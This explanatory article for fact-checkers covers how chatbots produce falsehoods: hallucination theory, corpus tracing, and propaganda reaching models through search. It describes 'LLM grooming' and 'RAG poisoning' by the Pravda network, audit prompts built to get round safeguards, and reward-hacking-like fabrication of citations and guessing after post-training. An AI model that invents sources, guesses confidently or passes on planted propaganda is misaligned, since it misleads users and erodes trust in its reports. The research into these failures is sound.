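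A pilot test showed the need for such a score. It used 995 questions that the model Qwen3 had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When the researchers added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In later tests on facts that the models had also answered perfectly, accuracy fell less for facts with high scores. Under pressure from other agents, Qwen3 lost 17.6 percentage points of accuracy on the top 35% of facts and 28.8 points on the bottom 35%. A chatbot can therefore give the same answer in every new chat and still change it when a search result contradicts it.

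Xu and colleagues scored only facts that the models had right, so applying the idea to falsehoods is an extrapolation, though a sensible one. Copilot, for example, reported a football match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham to the police. A tester could ask a model in several separate chats for the score, the scorers and the stadium. If the model had learned a published story about the match, some of those details should be the same each time. If it is inventing them, the score will probably change.

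### Ask other models

Two models that learned a false date from the same web pages will give the same date, which seldom happens when each invents one independently. Agreement between chatbots therefore seems to be a good sign of a repeated falsehood, provided that none of them used search, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Academic references are a convenient test because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked nearly 70,000 references from ten models against three databases. When at least three models named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. When one model named it in at least two of three runs, it was real 88.9% of the time. *GhostCite* (2026) also found that real references recurred across runs much more than invented ones, with average stability of up to 0.58, compared with 0.23 for invented references. So inventions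 tend to be one-offs, and a claim that several models share usually comes from existing text.

Errors in other fields overlap much more. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that, in code written in the programming language Rust, 55% of the nonexistent modules that models referred to came up in more than one model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The researchers offer overlapping training data as one explanation, along with similar post-training and design. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made a self-consistent error.

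Choosing a chatbot from a rival company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but Gorbett and colleagues show why a lower correlation may not matter much. The share of false claims that two models both accept also depends on how often each is wrong. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both will accept 0.5% if their errors are independent and 5% if they overlap as much as possible. In tests of 15 open models using probes, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share rose slightly.

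The kind of detail the models agree on also matters. Two models are unlikely to guess the same odd detail, such as an exact sum of money or a misspelled name, but they could easily guess the same round number or plausible software name. If three chatbots without search all give the same false quotation word for word, they very probably learned it from published text, whereas three that give the same false month may have made the same guess.

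### Look for an earlier copy

The most convincing evidence that a model repeated a falsehood is an earlier text containing the same falsehood. The tester searches for the most distinctive part, such as the quotation or the name together with the number, and compares the date of the earliest copy with the model's knowledge cutoff and the date of the answer. A page from before the cutoff could have been in the training corpus. A page published after the cutoff but before the answer could have reached the model only through search or the user, and a page published after the answer can't be the source.

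Pages written after a chatbot's answer can easily mislead, because people publish what chatbots invent. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, conservatively estimates that 146,932 invented references got into papers in 2025 alone. A search for the Maccabi match against West Ham now turns up official reports and news articles that mention it, all written after Copilot's answer. A future model could learn about the match from such pages, and it would then be repeating the falsehood rather than inventing it.

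So far, models seem to invent most of their fake references rather than repeat them from training data. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found that the references they fabricated were generally new, and that they rarely reproduced fabricated ones already circulating in the literature.

Finding no earlier copy of a false claim is weaker evidence than finding one. Naser had a model search the web for 75 references that the databases had failed to match, and 8 turned out to be real. News is probably harder to search than scientific literature, since publishers delete pages or put them behind paywalls, and many false claims start in videos or private messages. For a claim about a foreign country, the tester should also search in that country's language.

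### Search the training corpus

A few developers publish all of their models' training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, does this for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo answer with the model's full training data, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

OLMoTrace relies on infini-gram, a search engine for very large bodies of text, introduced in *Infini-gram* (2024). Infini-gram sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can find any phrase in a few lookups instead of reading the whole corpus. OLMoTrace uses this index to find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, meaning those that are long or contain rare words, and fetches up to ten documents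 for each. It then merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how closely they match the question and the answer. The whole process takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer.

In one of OLMoTrace's examples, OLMo generates the statement that the Space Needle tower in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool highlights those words and shows training documents that contain them, often with the address of the original page. A fact-checker can trace a false answer the same way and read the surrounding text, which may be satire, a quotation or a debunking.

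Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. A short phrase may occur in thousands of unrelated documents. The tool also finds only exact wording, so it misses claims that the model learned and then paraphrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found this weakness in computer code, where renaming a few items broke long passages into short, common fragments and the true source no longer came first. For a news claim, searching the corpus for several wordings, or for a rare name together with a number, can therefore help.

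### When the results conflict

The two most informative results are whether repeated answers agree and whether an older copy exists.

| Answers in new chats, search off | Copy from before the cutoff | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Differ | None found | The model invented the claim |
| Agree | Found | The model learned it in training |
| Agree | None found | A stable invention, or a copy that the search missed |
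| Differ | Found | Competing versions in the training text, or a chance match |

A model may invent the same falsehood repeatedly when one guess fits much better than the others. The Rust study suggests that gaps in the training data lead different models to make similar mistakes, and a nonexistent module with an obvious name is an easy guess for all of them. Habits from post-training can also produce repeated inventions. Gemini's repeated denial that NASA astronauts had been stuck in space may be an example. Semantic entropy would be low in such a case, and a search for the original "myth" would find nothing.

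The opposite can happen when the training text contains both a falsehood and its correction. If a model gives the false version five times and the true one five times, the entropy is 0.69 nats, about twice that of Chatbot B, even though the model learned both versions. The groups themselves are more informative than the entropy. Two recurring versions that have both been published suggest that the model learned them in training, while six versions that nobody has ever published suggest that it invented them.

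A true story with one invented detail can pass every check if the tester only checks the answer as a whole. Ten answers about the Birmingham refuse strike will probably agree on the city, the union and the dispute over pay, and a web search will turn up hundreds of articles. Neither result shows where Perplexity got the quotations that the BBC could not find. Farquhar and colleagues addressed this problem by checking each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy identified the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were true. A fact-checker can do this by hand by asking a neutral question about what the union leader said and searching for the exact words.

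Outsiders can't search the training corpora of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because the companies keep them secret. Searching OLMo's corpus instead can show that a false claim was on the public web by a certain date, which makes it more likely that another company collected it too. But each company filters its text differently, and some license material that OLMo doesn't have. So for these chatbots, "learned in training" is still an inference, even when many checks agree. An entry in the record might read: "same false date in nine of ten new chats with search off; earliest copy found on a news site, March 2025, ten months before the cutoff".

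## Why models invent details that no source contains

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 paper that reported DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays, gives two causes for such inventions. A model pretrained on a limited amount of text will get some facts wrong, even if every sentence in that text is true. Developers then compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which favors models that guess. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

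Both versions call any plausible falsehood a "hallucination". But their proofs assume a corpus without errors, so they cover only invented falsehoods.

### Judging statements and writing them

The argument starts by using a language model to sort statements into true and false. The model gives every possible statement a probability, so a tester can count statements above some threshold as true and the rest as false. If this method misclassifies many statements, the model will also write many false ones.

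The judge's test contains equal numbers of true statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and false ones, picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. The threshold is 1/E, and the bound is

model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it.

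Suppose the judge rejects 30% of the true statements and accepts no false ones. True statements make up half the test, so the judge's error rate is 15%. The judge rejects statements to which the model gives a very low probability. If δ is zero, 30% of what the model writes also falls below the threshold. Nearly all of that 30% must be false, because there are relatively few true statements below the threshold and each has a tiny probability. The model's error rate is therefore about 30%, twice the judge's.

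The bound is only useful when plausible falsehoods far outnumber valid answers. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the paper covers such questions with a separate theorem. The model must also be well calibrated. Pretraining tends to make it so, because a model that put too much or too little probability above the threshold could improve its predictions by rescaling them. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards some answers over others.

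A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes an error, and neither does one that only recites documents from its corpus. The bound allows this because δ is large for both models, and both are bad at predicting new text. The theorem therefore concerns models that predict text well after training on a finite corpus, whether or not they are neural networks or write one token at a time.

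### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern connects one person's birthday to another's. The model can only guess birthdays that are missing from its training data, so its error rate on such arbitrary facts depends on how many of them the data lacks.

The corpus itself offers an estimate. Alan Turing devised a method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, for estimating how likely the next observation is to be something new. The estimate is the share of past observations that have occurred exactly once. If many of the species in a naturalist's collection are there as a single specimen, the next catch will quite often be a new species. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, applied this idea to language models, and the later paper extended it to questions and to answers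 of "I don't know". Its bound holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question is answered only once in the corpus, and w is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question.

Suppose a corpus of news reports has 100 million sentences that each give the day of the year on which something happened. Of these, 80 million are about events whose dates appear in many articles, such as elections and disasters. The other 20 million are each about an event whose date appears in no other sentence, such as a council vote, a court hearing or a road accident.

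| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of dates given once, s | 0.200 |
| 2/w, with 364 wrong dates | − 0.005 |
| (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | − 0.015 |
| Calibration error δ, assumed | − 0.020 |
| Lower bound on the error rate | 0.160 |

At least 16% of a base model's responses to such questions should then be false dates, even if the model memorizes all 20 million dates that were reported only once. The number of once-reported dates shows how many similar events are missing from the corpus, and the model invents dates for those missing events. A real model probably also forgets some details that appeared only once in its training data, which would add to the errors.

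The example is simpler than real news in two ways. Dates are not quite arbitrary, since a council may always meet on a Tuesday. The bound also assumes that people ask about events in the same proportions as the corpus mentions them. A reporter looking into an obscure court case is asking about something the corpus rarely mentions, so the error rate for that reporter could be far above 16%.

The estimate doesn't explain invented references well. Authors list their publications on web pages and in CVs, and other authors cite them, so few references should appear only once, yet models still invent them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest another cause, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They may well be right, but this explanation makes the theory harder to test, because a high error rate on well-covered facts would no longer be evidence against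 it.

### False training text is a separate cause

None of these steps requires a false sentence in the corpus. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists false training text separately, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", and has no theorem about it. Errors in the corpus should raise a model's error rate above the bound, and a later section explains how models learn them. An editor who finds an invented date therefore has no reason to suspect that somebody planted it, and removing false pages from the corpus would not have prevented it.

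Adding true text helps only if it covers the missing fact. The bound still applies even if the corpus contains many examples of people admitting that they don't know something, because those examples don't indicate which facts the model lacks.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it would otherwise invent something. The second half of the argument is that this hasn't happened reliably because benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, mostly reward guessing. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns zero. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, earns more on average than declining.

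The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, and state this rule in the question. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, while declining always scores zero. The table shows the expected score for a date with a 30% chance of being right and for one with an 80% chance.

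| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if 30% likely | Score if 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. The *Nature* version has the correct figure, 3.

The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues reported results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. Each model declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini ranks higher if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one. Under that rule, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56.

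Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers reviewed gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale and may score an unhelpful "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four older benchmarks also give no credit for declining.

A benchmark can influence a model that never trained on it, because developers use the scores to decide which data, methods and model versions to keep. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* distinguishes this selection from training on the benchmark's questions, and notes that new scoring rules would affect training only where a benchmark is also used as training data. This exposes a weakness in the argument about incentives, because developers set the rewards in their own post-training and could penalize wrong answers there without waiting for public leaderboards to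 change.

### Experiments on the once-seen estimate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the estimate by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on film facts listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Calibration also got worse, which helps explain why the share of false statements rose only half as fast.

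The pattern also appeared when Miao and Kearns fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 language models on invented biographies. They then repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each near the end of training. This made the smallest T5 model overconfident about those examples and cut its false statements by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%.

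These results support the direction of the effect, but they don't justify using the formula to predict a chatbot's error rate. Miao and Kearns report that the exact relationship varied with the type and size of model and with the data, and the models were tiny by current standards. The paper's listed reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, have the same initials and employers as two of the researchers behind the theory.

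Another problem is the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the original 2023 bound gives no information for a large enough corpus unless it makes an assumption of this kind. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, argue that the assumption is wrong for science, where some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. They trained models on materials science and genomics data with different shares of facts that appeared only once. Models that had seen more such facts correctly predicted more results published after their knowledge cutoffs.

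News has some of this structure too. A football match is more likely to end 2–1 than 9–7, so a model with no information about a match will sometimes guess the score correctly. A fact-checker who confirms a detail in an answer therefore can't conclude that the model had a source for it.

Post-training may matter more than the theory suggests. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, saved at different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the three base models.

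This would make sense if training had rewarded answers that seem well sourced. But before running the tests, Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. Another possible explanation is that models that follow instructions supply references when asked, while base models often don't. Naboulsi concludes that rewards may play a role but that this is unproven, and that settling it would require changing the reward during training.

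### Whether a model can tell when to decline

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, records which words occur together and has no access to the world those words describe. It must always produce another token, and where its training text is sparse, it fills the gap with something that fits. On this view, "I don't know" is just another learned phrase, and a model can't learn when to use it from better scoring. They recommend an outside program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks those it can't confirm. In their earlier experiments, such a program stopped every false answer.

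*Why Language Models Hallucinate* responds to earlier claims that hallucination is inevitable by describing a system that would never hallucinate. The system answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and declines everything else. But this design is close to what Ackermann and Emanuilov recommend, and it doesn't show that a language model could avoid hallucinating on its own.

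GPT-5-mini's results are better evidence. With no instructions about guessing, it declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions and was right on about 43% of those it answered. When told that guessing carried no penalty, it answered nearly all of them, but the share of all questions it got right rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. It was therefore right on roughly 9% of the questions it would otherwise have declined. The model had been declining mostly where it would have been wrong, which it could not have done without some usable signal of what it knew. The probes described in the previous section, which detected errors from a model's internal numbers, also suggest that such a signal exists.

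The signal is far from perfect. Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models of late 2025, with the scoring rule stated in each question. The models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

The researchers also tried a simple safeguard without stating any scoring rule. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point.

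| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it. When the question stated a penalty, the safeguard raised all four scores. It also raised them slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case the researchers used a different version that picked the better of the two answers.

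Like semantic entropy, this safeguard would miss a falsehood that the model gives every time.

Later models still differ widely in how often they decline. AA-Omniscience measures how often a model that fails to answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The website Live in the Future quotes rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are secondhand, but such large differences suggest that developers have considerable control over how often models guess. In news audits, chatbots have become less likely to decline.

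People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. An editor can add a line such as "Answer only if you are more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses nine points and 'I don't know' loses none". Judging by the SimpleQA results, the chatbot should then refuse more often, but the answers it does give will probably be right less than 90% of the time. The rule also penalizes all errors equally, so a wrong date for a council vote loses the same nine points as a false accusation of a crime.

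## When the falsehood comes from search results

A web search can give a model facts it would otherwise have to guess, but the results may also contain falsehoods. If the model repeats one, the link in its answer makes the claim look checked.

In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, which assesses the risk of disinformation on news sites, asked two models whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russia's defense ministry had falsely announced that it had, and Russian state media had repeated the claim, but no mainstream outlet had covered it. Mistral Large answered yes and cited the ministry without any caveat. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to the ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

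### Where a false page gets in

A chatbot usually bases its search query on the user's question, so a question that assumes a falsehood tends to produce a search for it. For example, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" contains the words that a false article about such a ban would use. ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, found that, of the chatbots it tested, ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources and was the most influenced by biased wording.

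The language of the question can matter even more. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from a NATO-accredited research center in Riga, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search products during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian.

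The search engine then ranks the pages in its index. A false page can rank first because it matches the query closely, because its publisher has tuned it for search engines, or because there is nothing better to find. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from an American think tank, points out that premium newspapers usually have paywalls or block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. State media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to read. For Volnoye, no reliable pages existed. Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic that reliable sources have covered so little that a search returns mostly unreliable ones.

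Chatbot products often give the model excerpts instead of whole pages. An excerpt from a fact check may include the rumor without the verdict, and an excerpt from a satirical page may lack the satire label. A false claim can also come from a reputable page. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited sites from the Pravda network, the group of pro-Russian websites behind several of the chatbot answers about the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu.

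When the model writes the answer, it may keep the attribution or drop it. GDI asked Mistral Large about Volnoye eight times and got four kinds of answer. The model either found no evidence for the claim, attributed it and warned that Russian claims can be exaggerated, attributed it without a warning, or stated it as fact. The searches may have returned different pages each time, which could explain the variation.

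Citations are an imperfect record of how search results shape an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways during GDI's test, and one of them left no citations, so the researchers had to work out the sources from the text of the answers. NewsGuard, which rates news websites, found that some chatbots correctly rejected a false claim but still cited articles promoting it.

### Repeat the question with search off

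To find out whether a falsehood came from a search, the tester first opens every cited page and looks for the claim itself, not just the topic. The tester then asks the same question in about ten new chats with search on and ten with search off. The table shows how to read the results.

| Claim on a cited page | Claim with search off | Most likely explanation | Also possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Disappears | The model took it from that page | It came from another page that the search returned |
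| Yes | Remains | The model learned it in training, or the question suggested it | The page reinforced it |
| No | Disappears | It came from an uncited page, or from one that has since changed | The model misread or embellished an accurate page |
| No | Remains | It came from training, the question or a stable invention | An uncited page also contained it |

An editor who finds the false claim on a cited page will usually look no further, but correcting that page won't fix the answer if the model also gives it without searching. If it does, rewording the question neutrally can show whether the user supplied the claim.

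Small differences between the two sets of chats mean little. If the claim appears in eight of ten answers with search on and one of ten with search off, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. If it appears in three of ten with search on and one of ten with search off, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 29% of the time.

A claim that disappears when search is turned off may still be in the training data. The model may have learned the claim so weakly that it declines to answer without search, but states it confidently once a page supports it. Turning search off can also change the system prompt, so the missing pages may not be the only difference. For an event after the model's knowledge cutoff, the test mainly shows whether the question itself prompts the claim. Some products, such as Google's AI Overviews, are part of a search engine and can't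 be tested with search off.

Another test is to leave search on but block the suspect pages. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), although GDI notes that the sample was too small to show a difference. The claims may have reached the model through sites not on the list. Someone who can't block sites can instead paste the suspect page's text into a new chat with search off and ask a neutral question. If the answer repeats the claim, the page is enough to produce it, though it may not have been the source the first time.

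### The Pravda network and the theory of LLM grooming

The Pravda network, named after the Russian word for "truth", has operated since April 2022. It republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counts about 150 sites. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, found that they are administered by a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea and use search engine optimization to rank higher.

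Very few people read these sites. One of the network's English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, while the Russian state broadcaster RT's site had 14.4 million. Yet the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. In *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), the group concluded that the network "appears to be set up to flood" language models with pro-Kremlin content. It called this tactic LLM grooming, or publishing large amounts of propaganda so that language models learn or retrieve it.

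NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This shows that someone in Russian propaganda had thought of influencing AI, but NewsGuard gives no evidence that Dougan runs the network. The network's lack of readers also suggests that it targets AI models, though an automated network is cheap to run and might continue even if neither people nor chatbots read it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) adds that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

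Even if the network does target language models, it may not be succeeding. Two audits in the spring of 2025 produced very different estimates of its effect.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 6, 2025 | Tested April 22, 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 questions, each asked eight times per chatbot |
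| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as false | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
| False answers | About 151 (33.55%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers with links to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

Differences in the questions explain part of the gap. Only a third of NewsGuard's prompts were neutral. Another third assumed the claim was true, and the rest were designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each prompt style or chatbot, so the rate for neutral questions could be far below 33%. Alyukov and colleagues used neutral yes-or-no questions, published all of them and asked each chatbot to list its sources.

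The wording of the questions can't explain everything. Both audits included the same neutrally worded question about whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, a claim that came from a staged video. Four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots repeated it as fact and cited the network. Six weeks later, Grok still linked to the network in six of its eight answers, although a link doesn't mean that the answer endorsed the claim.

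Timing may also have lowered the second set of figures. NewsGuard explained in its report why several of the claims were false, and Axios publicized the report in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). By April, a search for those claims could therefore return reliable pages that did not exist when NewsGuard ran its test. The companies also had time to respond.

Neither audit shows that the network caused most of the false answers it counted. In NewsGuard's audit, at most 56 of about 151 false answers linked to the network. Some of the others came from two chatbots that don't cite sources, which could have used the network's sites without linking to them. But the network mostly republishes other people's material, so a chatbot can also repeat one of its claims without retrieving its sites. In the other audit, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked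 to the network. Of the 34 answers that did link to it, only four used the link to support a false claim. Another ten presented the claim as a matter of conflicting reports, which is also misleading when one side is fabricated.

### The case for data voids

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids because all 34 links to the network appeared in answers to questions about obscure claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Their three general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, concerned claims that mainstream media had covered and debunked, and none of the answers linked to the network. If grooming had worked broadly, they argue, links should have appeared in those answers too.

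This pattern fits the theory, but it rests on few questions. Only five of the thirteen questions produced any links, and another five obscure questions produced none. Five questions chosen at random would have included none of the three general ones about 20% of the time. Most of the links also came from one chatbot, Copilot, which supplied 28 of the 34 and, on three questions, linked to the network every time.

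Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out hallucination. They consider it unlikely because several chatbots supported the same false claims, and independent hallucinations probably wouldn't match. That argument would be stronger for open questions, because two chatbots can easily give the same wrong answer to a yes-or-no question.

GDI's 2026 test targeted data voids, with questions built from claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the false or contested claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that attributed the claim or warned about it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers. Claude's result could therefore be reported as 70% or 20%, depending on the scoring rule. GDI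 chose only topics with little coverage, so neither figure indicates how often an ordinary user would see such an answer.

### Larger studies in 2026

Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) describes an automated audit that put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Some questions came from Kremlin propaganda and others from ordinary news about Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of the answers to the propaganda questions agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and the share was lower for the ordinary questions. The models ranked differently depending on the measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's perspective, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

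Greene and Shapiro's *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026) criticizes earlier audits for asking few questions and not explaining how they chose them. A large automated audit avoids both problems, but its results depend on how well the software recognizes propaganda in an answer. The results also average over many topics, so the overall rate of propaganda can be low even when the rate in data voids is high.

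The British think tank Demos got a higher figure with a narrower test. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, Demos analyzed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organization under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them. The Demos researchers also describe "RAG poisoning", in which propagandists put false material on credible-looking sites so that chatbots retrieve it. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved text.)

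The Latvian study doesn't fit either theory well. Only 1% of the citations to hostile sources were to the Pravda network, while most were to openly Russian state media and institutions. Such citations did not increase before the election, which Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take as a sign that they resulted mainly from how the products search, not from a coordinated campaign. But hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, which is the opposite of what a simple data-void theory predicts. Perhaps a topic with plenty of coverage in Latvian has much less independent coverage in Russian. The answers were generally factual, so the main problem with these citations is that the assistants rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated.

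### What would settle the dispute

Both explanations can be true, because propagandists could groom models by deliberately filling data voids. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network does this, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Counting its articles on subjects that Western media have and haven't covered would test their argument.

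If grooming works through training, a model should repeat the network's claims with search off, but only if the claims were published before its knowledge cutoff. Neither of the 2025 audits tested this. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, as ordinary users do. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, but this doesn't show that the articles changed any chatbot's answers.

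If the cause is retrieval, researchers could ask chatbots the same questions before and after a reliable outlet first covers a claim. If the data-void theory is right, links to the network will become rare after that coverage. If they remain common, the network's search optimization or the number of its copies must be helping. Researchers could also compare claims that appear on two of the network's sites with claims that appear on fifty, choosing claims with similar coverage elsewhere. If chatbots link to the network more often for the widely copied claims, that would be evidence that flooding works.

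### How models weigh one source against another

When a search returns both good and bad pages, the answer depends on which ones the model uses. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, so that no model could know the answers from training. GPT-4o wrote the documents in the style of seven sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to anonymous conspiracy writing, and each had a web address or another source label. Ahdritz and Kleiman instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

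In one task, the only relevant document was unreliable, and the model was supposed to decline to answer. In another, a reliable and an unreliable document gave different figures. In the third, the model had to write a summary from one document of each kind without using facts from the unreliable one. The table shows the error rates when the unreliable document was anonymous and any reliable one imitated *The New York Times*.

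| Model | Only the unreliable document | Two documents that disagree | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 7% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 6% | 31% |
| o3 | 100% | 5% | 42% |

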